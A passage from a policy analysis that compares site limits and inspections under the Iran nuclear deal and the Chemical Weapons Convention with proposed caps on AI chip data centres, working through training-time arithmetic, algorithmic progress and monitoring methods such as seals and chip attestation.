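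The agreement treated Fordow more strictly than Natanz, even though Natanz kept almost five times as many centrifuges. Annex I sets out the terms without giving reasons. The most likely reason is that other governments would have had fewer ways to respond to a breakout at Fordow, even if it gave them as many months' warning. They might use the warning for diplomacy or sanctions, or as a last resort bomb the plant. The enrichment halls at Natanz lie under earth and concrete, but Iran built Fordow inside a mountain, where very few conventional bombs could reach it. Iran had also begun Fordow in secret, which made its purpose harder to trust.

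Demolishing Fordow would have given the other governments more security, but Iran would presumably have resisted. Converting the plant let Iran keep the building, some machines and a scientific programme. It also left Iran able to resume enrichment there, which it later did.

### The chemical weapons rule and its exceptions

The CWC requires members to destroy their chemical weapons plants, which it defines broadly. The Conference on Disarmament's *Draft Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (1992), the text negotiated in Geneva, included any equipment that a state had designed, built or used since 1946 for the final stage of making a Schedule 1 chemical. It exempted the single small-scale facility and any plant able to make less than a tonne a year. Without the exemption for the single facility, members would have had to destroy a plant that another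 part of the treaty allowed them to run.

Part VI of the Chemical Weapons Convention's verification annex limits a member's stock of these chemicals to one tonne for all permitted purposes combined. A member may also acquire no more than a tonne in any year, whether by making the chemicals, importing them or taking them from old weapons stocks. Within these limits, it may hold only the types and amounts that the permitted purposes justify, so a member that needs only 20 kg may not keep a tonne.

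At the single small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total. The production lines must not be set up for continuous operation, in which ingredients flow in and product flows out without a break. A batch process has to stop while workers empty the vessel and prepare it for the next batch, so it makes less in a year from equipment of the same size.

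The US government wrote in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, that these limits were meant to restrict large-scale production and so give other countries more confidence in how the plant was being used. The limits alone do not keep a plant's output under a tonne a year. If each litre of vessel yielded 100 grams of product per batch (a figure chosen only for illustration), 500 litres would yield 50 kg per batch, and a plant would reach a tonne after twenty batches. Inspectors therefore check the amounts produced as well as the vessels. The 500-litre total also excludes vessels of five litres or less, and the convention does not limit how many of those a plant may have.

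The convention allows each member more than one plant for Schedule 1 chemicals, although summaries often say it allows only one. The OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) lists one single small-scale facility, one other facility for protective purposes, and one or more for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes. Small laboratories are allowed in addition to these.

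| Facility | Number per country | Permitted purposes | Most it may make in a year | Limits on vessels | Declared and routinely inspected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | Research, medical, pharmaceutical, protective | One tonne, the national ceiling | Yes | Yes |
| Other protective facility | One | Protective | 10 kg | No | Yes |
| Other research, medical or pharmaceutical facility | Any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg | No | Yes |
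| Laboratory | Any number | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g | No | No |

Protective work, such as testing gas masks, has the tightest limits on location, probably because it is the closest to a weapons programme. A country may make chemicals for this work at no more than two plants, so a military laboratory elsewhere may not make even a few grams.

The laboratories don't have to declare anything, because the American government and others thought routine checks on such small amounts were impractical. A member that suspects one of them can still ask for a special inspection. Taken literally, the exemption would let ten thousand laboratories make just under 100 grams each, almost a tonne in total, without routine inspections. The national ceiling would still apply, but nobody would be adding up the amounts.

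Few organisations want Schedule 1 chemicals. *Schedule 1 Information and Forms*, a guide for companies on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, describes their commercial uses as limited. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, a law firm's note, estimated that the Schedule 1 restrictions would affect about ten American companies, and said that the government and its contractors did almost all American production and use.

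The OPCW has guidelines for verifying that a country replacing its single small-scale facility, or its facility for protective purposes, has stopped the old plant before starting the new one. Without this check, a country could run two plants while claiming to be moving from one to the other.

### How negotiators settled on one plant

In an early proposal, the United States (1983) suggested that each country should hold as little as possible of the most toxic chemicals for protective purposes, and never more than a tonne. A country that made them for those purposes would have to use a single specialised plant, whose capacity limit was left for negotiators to agree. The single-plant rule did not apply to research or medicine.

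Negotiators then had to decide what to do about everyone else who used the chemicals. Thomas Bernauer, a researcher at a United Nations institute in Geneva who followed the talks to the end of 1989, explains in *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1990) that thousands of chemical plants might need monitoring, and that treating them all alike would waste resources and might be impossible. In 1985 Sweden proposed sorting chemicals into three groups by the risk they posed, each with its own rules. The strictest rules, including the limits on production, would apply to chemicals with little or no civilian use. This is probably the main reason negotiators could accept a rule as severe as one plant, since few companies would lose anything and inspectors could concentrate on a few sites.

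The socialist countries wanted no production outside the single plant. The United States thought this unrealistic because it would interfere with civilian work, especially in the pharmaceutical industry. Sweden was willing to consider very small laboratory quantities. The socialist countries began to shift in 1987 and 1988 over nitrogen mustard, a chemical weapon that doctors also use to treat cancer. Once they had accepted an exception for it, the talks moved on to small amounts of other Schedule 1 chemicals. American and Soviet negotiators then worked out the two thresholds, 100 g and 10 kg, and the full conference took them up in 1989. Bernauer attributes the figures to bargaining and reports no calculation of how much nerve agent an army would need.

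Some exceptions remained in dispute. By the end of 1989, Bernauer writes, negotiators had dropped the idea of letting a second plant make more than 100 g for protective purposes, yet the final treaty allows such a plant to make up to 10 kg. They were still considering whether to allow protective work in one laboratory making less than 100 g, up to 20 of them, or an unspecified number. The United States and other Western countries opposed government approval for laboratories doing medical and other research, since much of this work took place in companies and universities. The Soviet Union wanted governments to approve and declare every laboratory, though it did not ask for systematic inspection. The treaty largely adopted the Western position on laboratories and does not require them to be declared. It also excluded protective work from them, possibly in return.

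The vessel limits came from a failure to measure capacity. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (February 1989) still limited the single plant to a capacity of one tonne a year, in brackets because delegations had not agreed on the figure, and left the method of measuring capacity blank. Technical experts had suggested dividing a plant's output by the hours it had run, then multiplying by the hours it was available in a year and by the number of production units. But they had not settled how many hours to assume. Continuous, batch and multi-product plants would each need a different figure.

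For the single plant, negotiators limited the size of the vessels and the way the lines could run, both of which an inspector can see. In 1989 the proposals for the vessel limit were 1, 10 and 100 litres, and the treaty adopted the largest. These rules are less exact than a capacity limit would have been, but they are much easier to check and leave two sides who distrust each other with less to argue about.

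### Two defence sites, later one

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited sites for a different reason, which was to restrict how much territory each side could defend. It allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to defend only two areas each against long-range missiles, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos. Each area could have up to 100 interceptors, and the centres of the two areas had to be at least 1,300 km apart. A protocol signed in 1974 reduced the number of areas to one. The Soviet Union kept its defences around Moscow, and the United States briefly operated a site in North Dakota. The treaty ended in 2002 after the United States withdrew. Because an interceptor protects only the area around it, neither country could defend its whole territory, which the other might have seen as preparation for a first strike. A limit on the location of AI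 chips would not restrict their reach in this way, because people anywhere can use a model that runs in one data centre.

### One national AI site

A government could copy the Natanz rule by allowing large groups of AI chips at only one place in the country. Any large data centre elsewhere would then be a violation, regardless of its owner or purpose. This would make construction much easier to interpret, since a second hall with heavy cooling and its own power supply would be strong grounds for suspicion.

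Limiting a country's AI chips to one site would be difficult because people use them for everyday services. A country with five million H100-equivalents would need about 7 gigawatts at that site, roughly the output of seven large nuclear reactors. A fire or a cut cable there could interrupt services nationwide, and the government would also worry that an enemy could bomb all its computing at once. Few governments would accept this for computing that their hospitals and banks depend on.

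Allowing only one site for AI would also work against the purpose of a site cap. Separative work adds up wherever a state does it, so two plants with 2,500 centrifuges each can do as much as one plant with 5,000, as long as the state can ship the gas between them. Bringing the machines together at Natanz therefore made inspection easier and gave Iran almost no extra capacity. Chips, however, work better for a large training run when they are in one building, because they need fast links. One national site would probably be the best training machine the country could build. An agreement could prevent that only by capping the site at a level too low to serve the country's users.

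The rule makes more sense if it covers only training. A country could have one site for its largest training runs, while other data centres ran finished models for customers. Far fewer organisations train the largest models than use them, so the rule would affect fewer people. But it would limit what every other data centre could be used for, and limits on use are the hardest to check.

Fordow is also a precedent for banning a restricted activity from places where other governments could not respond to a violation. For AI, this might mean no large training sites in tunnels or on closed military bases. The argument is weaker between nuclear powers, because although the United States could contemplate bombing an Iranian plant, it is hard to believe that it would readily bomb a Chinese data centre, or that China would bomb an American one. A more modest reason to ban hardened sites is that it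 would help inspectors get in.

### Many capped sites

A rule that allowed any number of AI sites, each under a cap, would resemble the 10 kg rule for research and medical plants. But the chemical rule also has a national ceiling, which a hundred plants producing at their limit would reach. Without a similar ceiling on computing, a government could double its total by doubling its number of sites.

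The cap would also determine how much work inspectors had. With a cap of 10,000 H100-equivalents per site, a country with two million would need at least 200 sites, and halving the cap would double that number. A low cap would make each site less dangerous, but it would give inspectors many more sites to visit and make an additional data centre harder to notice. If only one site were permitted, any other would stand out.

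A rule would also have to define a site. An owner could put up ten buildings on one campus, join them with optical fibre and call them ten sites. The missile defence treaty handled a similar question by setting a minimum distance between the two areas. For chips, connection speed between buildings matters more than distance, although distance adds delay. A workable definition would probably have to treat buildings joined by fast links as one site, even if different companies owned them.

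### Tiers copied from the chemical exceptions

A tiered scheme would copy the chemical rule most closely. One national site would do the largest training runs under constant monitoring. A smaller government site might test models for dangerous abilities, as the protective plant tests equipment against nerve agent. Companies, universities and hospitals could run any number of medium-sized sites, which they would declare and inspectors would visit. Small groups of chips would be exempt. Scher and colleagues' plan to keep any sizeable group of chips in monitored facilities already implies a threshold below which nobody would check.

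The chemical tiers work largely because there is so little demand for the chemicals. The exemption for laboratories could in theory hide a tonne of nerve agent spread across thousands of them, but they have no reason to make any. AI chips are in demand almost everywhere, so the exempt tier would fill up with small companies, research groups and people with powerful computers at home, and a cheat would be hard to pick out among them. AI thresholds would also need frequent revision, perhaps every year or two, because chips and training methods improve so fast. By contrast, members of the CWC first added chemicals to Schedule 1 in changes that took effect in 2020, 23 years after the treaty began, and existing plants that worked with those chemicals then had to declare themselves.

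The vessel limits are harder to copy, but parts of them have a reasonable equivalent. A 100-litre vessel limits how much a plant can make in one batch. For chips, the nearest equivalent to vessel size is the size of the largest group joined by fast links, which strongly affects how large a model the group can train efficiently. The ban on continuous production lines would become a ban on fast links between groups. One copy of a finished model usually runs on a fairly small group of chips, and the copies don't need to exchange results. An operator could therefore still run thousands of separate groups for millions of users in a building badly suited to training a large model.

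The chemical weapons rule's 500-litre total would not work for AI computing sites. It depends on a country needing so little nerve agent that one small plant is enough. A similar cap on all the chips at a site would restrict ordinary services as much as training, unless it was set too high to restrict training much.

Limits on links also have weaknesses. Replacing a chemical plant's vessels means rebuilding much of the plant, but the operator of a computing site could add cables and switches more quickly, perhaps between inspections. Groups of chips with slow links between them can also do some training. Developers now improve models partly by having them attempt huge numbers of tasks and learn from the results, and such groups can do much of that work. Restricting the links would therefore slow a secret training run, but by an uncertain amount that would depend on methods that change from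 year to year.

The CWC doesn't apply its single-plant rule to the chemicals in Schedules 2 and 3, many of which have large commercial markets. Members must declare their plants and accept inspections, but the treaty doesn't limit how much they make. The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site explains that the rules are looser because these chemicals pose less risk and larger commercial production is harder to verify. Most AI computing would resemble these commercial chemicals because so many people use it, however dangerous the largest training runs may be. Chemical negotiators made their first exception to the single-plant rule for one cancer drug, whereas negotiators of an AI agreement would face requests from almost every industry from the start. They could probably defend a one-site rule only for the few largest training runs.

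## What a cap on an AI site would count, and how much warning it would give

Even a rule that covered only the few largest training sites would need a numerical limit. Negotiators could defend a limit of 5,060 centrifuges because they could convert the number of machines into months of warning. The same kind of calculation works for a site cap, with chips in place of centrifuges and FLOP in place of separative work. But most published proposals for limiting AI computing put the limit on the training run, and none appears to set a clear numerical ceiling on what one site may hold.

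### The nearest proposals

The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. To enforce this, governments would find existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory, and gather them in monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. These limits apply to training runs and unmonitored chips, so a monitored facility could still hold 100,000 chips.

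Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaign group, and found four with specific thresholds. Three of the four are in *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025).

| Proposal | Bans training runs above | Bans computing speeds above | Requires a licence or monitoring above |
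|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>23</sup> for further training of an existing model | No figure | 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second |

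The two bans on computing speed, equivalent to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, come closest to a site cap. Koopmanschap and Barten don't specify in their table whether the bans apply to a building, a company or a single model, and they would be site caps only if they applied to a building.

Al Ramiah and colleagues also discuss limiting the size of clusters, which are groups of chips joined by fast links. Manufacturers could build the limit into the chips, or regulators could make data centres use slower cables. They would use a cluster limit only alongside a direct check on total computing, because a developer could split a run into smaller tasks that each obey the limit. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists data centres above a computing or networking limit among the violations inspectors should look for, but does not specify the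 limit.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold for single data centres but did not ban any. Companies had to report any data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP per second and internal links of 100 gigabits per second, according to the law firm Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

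Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would cap the abilities of AI models. In the group's scenario, *AI 2040*, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), they would move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres that each side could audit, then raise a shared ceiling on capabilities at the same pace.

### From chips to days

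The time a site needs for a training run is

time = training FLOP / (chips × FLOP per second per chip × utilisation),

where utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the run achieves in practice. As an illustration, suppose that each chip does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and utilisation is 40 percent. A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents then does 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> useful FLOP per second and reaches 10<sup>26</sup> in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A site with 10,000 takes about 290 days. The same assumptions give the other times below.

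| Chips at the site | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A government that wanted a year's warning of a 10<sup>26</sup> run would have to cap each site at about 7,900 chips. A limit of about 4,900 IR-1 centrifuges would similarly have kept Iran a year from a bomb's worth of uranium.

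When a proposal limits both the size of a run and the speed of the machines, dividing the first limit by the second gives the implied warning time. If the speed limits applied to sites, a site at the limit would need about eight years to finish a banned run under Miotti and colleagues' figures, and about 290 days under Aguirre's. Biden's order required reporting of training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and a data centre at the order's other threshold would reach that total in 29 days.

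The same arithmetic also supports the 16-chip limit in Scher and colleagues' draft. Sixteen chips would take about 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, where monitoring begins, and almost five years to reach the banned 10<sup>24</sup>. A monitored site with 100,000 chips, however, could pass 10<sup>24</sup> in about seven hours. That may be tolerable while inspectors are in the building, but it leaves no time to react if a government has just expelled them.

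Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that openly abandoned the agreement might build dangerous AI quickly because its chips would still exist, whereas rebuilding might take a decade or more if governments had dismantled the chips and the factories. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using today's AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and governments willing to enforce the rules would be enough. A site cap is a compromise between keeping the chips and dismantling them, because the chips would stay in use but misusing any one building would take longer.

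The formula covers only the run itself. A government would also need data, code and smaller trial runs, which would take extra time. But it could do much of that preparation legally before it broke the limits, just as Iran could have practised much of what it needed for a breakout. It would therefore be unwise to count on the extra months.

### Needing less computing every year

Enriching a bomb's worth of uranium takes about as much separative work now as it did in 1970, but the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling as researchers find more efficient methods. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate the improvement at about sixfold a year, which they checked by looking for newer models that matched older ones with less training. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to sixtyfold a year. Even the lowest rate compounds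 quickly. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that a model needing 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

Suppose a dangerous model takes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train when a cap comes into force. The table shows how long a 10,000-chip site would need to train an equally capable model in later years, at three rates of improvement. The last column gives the cap that would preserve a year's warning at the sixfold rate.

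| Years after the cap starts | Threefold a year | Sixfold a year | Sixtyfold a year | Cap for a year's warning, at sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 290 days | 290 days | 290 days | 7,900 chips |
| 1 | 96 days | 48 days | 5 days | 1,300 chips |
| 2 | 32 days | 8 days | 2 hours | 220 chips |
| 3 | 11 days | 32 hours | 2 minutes | 37 chips |

Sixtyfold annual gains seem unlikely to last three years. But a year of sixfold gains would shorten the warning about as much as replacing every IR-1 centrifuge at Natanz with an IR-6, which does about seven times as much enrichment work.

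Negotiators could lower the cap each year to keep up, but this would soon become impractical. To stay under it, a country with two million H100-equivalents would need about 250 sites at first and about 9,000 two years later. The cap would reach 16 chips, the group size that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, after three and a half years, or a little over five and a half at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues conclude that, if research continues at its historical pace, any verification system short of a draconian one could last only a few years.

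Counting in H100-equivalents allows for faster chips but not for better algorithms, which change how much a developer gets out of each FLOP.

New figures from Anthropic, a leading AI company, suggest that computing thresholds are already becoming less reliable for identifying capable models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with under 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. He credits algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability, though he still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His colleague Sam McCandlish said that a rule based only on a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold could miss capable models, and that Anthropic had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> since June, according to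 the Chinese outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A site with 10,000 chips reaches 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 29 days.

The disclosure started an argument on the forum LessWrong. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Plan A would publish advances in algorithms, on the assumption that monitors would already cover every cluster big enough to use them. Vladimir Nesov replied that the statement covered most of the year's models, so the strongest may well have used more. He added that what matters is the computing needed for the more dangerous abilities. He guessed that if Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and newer methods had since cut the requirement threefold, matching it would still take 10<sup>26</sup>. The worked example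 uses the same figure, so on Nesov's guess a 10,000-chip cap would give about nine and a half months' warning today and much less a year from now.

### How much warning is enough

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models how long a pause in AI development could hold between two rival countries. Gan assumes that both countries stop improving their AI models but keep installing chips, with total computing power doubling every six months. A secret restart therefore gets faster with each month of the pause. The trailing country would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, and 5.74 months if it restarted after two years.

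In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth keeping in month 19, when this window falls below 6.89 months. By then, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than either country gains from the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. Gan chose the inputs for illustration, so the exact months mean little, but the mechanism is a good argument for capping hardware as well as training runs. If the number of chips stopped growing, one cause of the shrinking window would be gone. A site cap would stop that growth only alongside a national ceiling.

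If governments need roughly seven months, a 10,000-chip cap initially gives them enough time, at 290 days. With sixfold annual progress, that time falls below seven months after about two months. The comparison is rough because catch-up time in Gan's model is not quite the same as the length of a training run, but the main difficulty is how quickly that time shrinks.

### Limits on research

The JCPOA addressed a milder version of this problem by limiting Iran's tests of advanced centrifuges. Those limits were fairly easy to check because nobody can prove a centrifuge design without building the machine and feeding it uranium. An AI researcher, however, can test many ideas on a small number of chips, and the result may be a few pages of mathematics, which cannot be put in sealed storage as Iran's surplus IR-2m centrifuges were.

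Scher and colleagues say they are not excited about banning research towards superintelligence, but they think it necessary. If algorithms improved steadily, governments would at least see that the training threshold was failing. Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, about two years of progress at once. A completely different approach to AI might need far less computing, in which case the agreement would fail whatever its thresholds.

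Governments would check the ban mostly by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence, since only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work. Inspectors would also check that the medium-sized runs the agreement allows used only approved methods, because an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. This check is the closest to the JCPOA's list of permitted centrifuge models, and probably the most promising. The interviews look weaker now that AI systems do a growing share of the research. McCandlish expects this could speed up progress even if training runs barely grow. Monitoring a short list of human experts would then reveal little about how much research was going on.

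Research still needs chips, which gives inspectors something physical to limit. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that researchers have to run experiments, some of which involve training large models, to develop and confirm new methods. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) models software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing to the power 0.45. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that AI caused 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half after accounting for the growth in research computing, and concludes that rules should limit that computing.

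Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a rule. Companies would log how they use their chips and publish the breakdown, and the rule would limit the share used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent. By Tadepalli's formula, with the same amount of labour, this would slow progress by about 40 percent. If the slowdown applied to the growth rate of efficiency, a sixfold annual gain would become a little under threefold. This would help, but the site cap would still lose most of its value within two years.

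Some methods also bring large gains only in large runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a technique that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and by a factor of four at 10<sup>25</sup>. Testing it at the larger scale would take a 1,000-chip site 290 days, so a low site cap could delay the discovery of such improvements for a long time. Davidson doubts that this dependence on scale would do much to slow AI that was improving itself, because of how he thinks companies measure their progress.

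The disagreement is partly over whether computing or ideas are the scarcer input to algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that computing for experiments is the only input that matters. If so, restricting chips would directly slow that progress. The paper acknowledges that its model would fail if AI systems began to improve algorithms quickly without extra hardware. Negotiators cannot tell in advance which input is scarcer, and the case for relying on a site cap is much stronger if it is computing.

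Plan A takes the opposite approach to Scher and colleagues and would make AI research public. Publication would prevent one side from gaining a secret lead, and both governments would know roughly how much computing a dangerous model needed, so they could adjust a cap together. But it would also give every improvement to anyone with hidden chips. The equivalent under the JCPOA would have been to publish the IR-8's design and rely on inspectors to find every workshop that copied it.

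### Where the comparison with uranium fails

In the dispute over Iran's breakout time, the rival figures for one bomb's worth of uranium differed by a factor of about two. The four AI proposals would ban training runs at thresholds ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, a thousandfold difference. At a 10,000-chip site, the lowest threshold would give three days' warning and the highest would give eight years'. Nobody knows how much computing a dangerous model takes, and the amount probably depends on whether the danger is designing weapons, breaking into computer systems or escaping human control.

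Scher and colleagues answer that uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low. The field has no reliable way to predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and a limit that turns out too high may be impossible to correct. Their argument is reasonable if the danger is as great as they believe.

Another answer is to measure models instead of machines. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a score for how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan objects that the later stages can make a model much more capable without changing the score. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of capability. Anthropic would rather have finished models tested,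 with outside evaluators involved. Such tests suit companies that cooperate, but a government breaking an agreement would not hand over its model, and testing a finished model comes too late to give warning. Chips are a cruder measure, but inspectors can count them before training starts.

The Claude Sonnet scores also show that an existing model gives its owner a head start, as Iran's low-enriched uranium did. Negotiators could cap the uranium stockpile, but a model's owner can keep secret copies of the weights. Scher and colleagues try to limit this advantage with their lower ceiling of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for further training. A site with 10,000 chips would pass that ceiling in about seven hours, so a site cap gives almost no warning of improvements to existing models.

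A state that wants a nuclear arsenal has to enrich uranium for each weapon, and other governments can respond in the meantime. A state needs to train an AI model only once, because it can then run as many copies as it has chips for. It might also steal the weights and skip the training, in which case the cap would give no warning. For these reasons, Scher and colleagues want the halt in place before anyone trains a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by being used. Once such a model existed, governments would have to control how people ran it as well as how developers trained it.

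The most practical objection to a cap is that the same chips can serve customers and train models. Unlike Iran's stored centrifuges, chips that serve customers already have power and cooling, and operators can switch them to training by loading different software. A site built only to serve customers may lack the fast links that a large training run needs. Still, all of a country's commercial computing is potential breakout capacity, and a cap low enough to be effective would restrict hospitals and shops along with AI developers.

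Dean and Larsen's scheme is one reply, since it would limit how companies use their computing but not how much they have. In their example, 51 percent of the chips serve customers after the change. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that almost any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips needs audited reports of how companies use them, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unchecked chips. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6 percent even when a company was trying to cheat. If that means 6 percent of its chips, a company with two million H100-equivalents could misuse 120,000 of them undetected, enough for a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about 24 days.

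A site cap avoids that weakness because inspectors don't have to know what the chips are doing. Its own weakness is that sites can be linked. If ten sites of 10,000 chips each trained one model together at half their normal efficiency, the 290 days would shrink to 58.

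## Monitoring a declared site

Operators could link capped sites together, so inspectors would have to check the cables leaving a building as well as the chips inside it. Most of their other work would follow the routine that the IAEA and the OPCW already use at declared sites. Inspectors verify a baseline inventory of what the site contains, then look for changes on later visits. Seals, cameras and instruments monitor the site between visits.

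### The declaration and the first count

A state that wants to open a single small-scale facility for Schedule 1 chemicals must tell the OPCW at least 180 days before the plant starts work. Under the verification annex of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it has to supply the precise location, a detailed technical description, diagrams and an inventory of the equipment. Any planned change to these details also needs 180 days' notice. Before the plant may operate, the state and the OPCW must sign a facility agreement that sets out how the plant will be inspected. Signing the agreement early avoids disputes during an inspection about which rooms inspectors may enter. At the initial inspection, inspectors compare the plant with the declaration and check the size of the vessels.

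Iran's baseline covered centrifuge parts as well as finished machines. The annex published by the EEAS required Iran to give the IAEA an inventory of every rotor tube and every bellows, the flexible joint that connects sections of a long rotor. It allowed inspectors to count and number each one for twenty years, including those inside working centrifuges. Rotors are hard to make, so a missing tube would have strongly suggested that there was a centrifuge somewhere else. The parties also had to agree on a template for describing each centrifuge model, since a cap on one model means little if they disagree about what counts as that model.

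A baseline can confirm only what a government has declared. The OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) says that inspectors verified the destruction of all Syria's declared chemical weapons in January 2016, but could never confirm that the declaration was accurate and complete.

Counting would be the easiest part of the routine to copy at a data centre. A common layout puts 32 H100s in a rack, so a site with 10,000 chips has about 313 racks, and two inspectors could walk past all of them in a day. They would also have to open some, because a rack might hold more or better chips than the owner declared. If one rack in twenty were misdeclared, opening 53 chosen at random would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would still have to search the whole building for undeclared racks, because sampling the declared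 ones cannot reveal them.

Chips are also easier to identify than centrifuges. Each has a serial number, and Nvidia's data-centre chips from the H100 onwards contain a unique secret key for signing messages. Cloud customers already use these signatures to check that their work is running on genuine hardware. An inspector could send every chip a random number and check the signed replies against the declaration, without opening a rack.

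Undeclared chips would not reply to such an electronic roll call, and chips in another building could reply over the network in place of missing ones unless inspectors timed the answers closely. The hardware protections are also weaker against someone with physical access to the machine. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and a security company demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, in which a device costing less than $1,000 extracted the keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove they are genuine. With those keys, the researchers could also get round the protections on Nvidia's chips. They did not extract the Nvidia chips' own keys, but a government that controls the building would have years to try and much better equipment. Inspectors would do well to attach their own numbered tags and use the electronic replies as a secondary check.

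### Seals, spares and broken machines

For fifteen years, the IAEA could use seals and cameras to continuously monitor Iran's surplus centrifuges, which were stored in Hall B at Natanz. Annex I also let the IAEA use electronic seals that report their own status to inspectors. The usual type closes a door or container with a loop of optical fibre, sends pulses of light through the loop, and records the time whenever they stop arriving. The seal makes it very hard to open the door without leaving evidence, though it cannot stop anyone from opening it.

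The agreement required more than sealing for one IR-1 cascade at the Natanz pilot plant. Iran kept the cascade in place but had to take out the rotors, inject epoxy resin into the pipes and remove the controls. Iran would have had to rebuild those pipes to reuse them, whereas the machines in Hall B stayed intact.

The IAEA had to confirm each centrifuge failure. Otherwise, Iran could have cheated by declaring a working centrifuge broken, drawing a replacement from storage and keeping both. The replacement also had to be of the same type, so Iran could not swap a broken IR-1 for an IR-2m.

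The seals would work just as well on racks of chips and need no new technology, but staff would have to open the racks often. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 H100s, and traced 148 of them to faulty chips and 72 to the chips' memory. Some of those faults probably needed only a restart. Even so, a site with 10,000 chips could expect one or two faulty chips a day, and staff would have to break and replace a seal for many of them.

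Inspectors could keep monitoring manageable by sealing the hall instead of every rack. Technicians would put failed chips in a sealed bin and take spares from a sealed store, and an inspector would compare the two once a week. As at Natanz, the inspector would need to confirm that the chips in the bin had failed, because an owner could report a working chip as dead and send it to a hidden site. Crushing the chips would prevent this, but owners often want to return faulty chips to the manufacturer.

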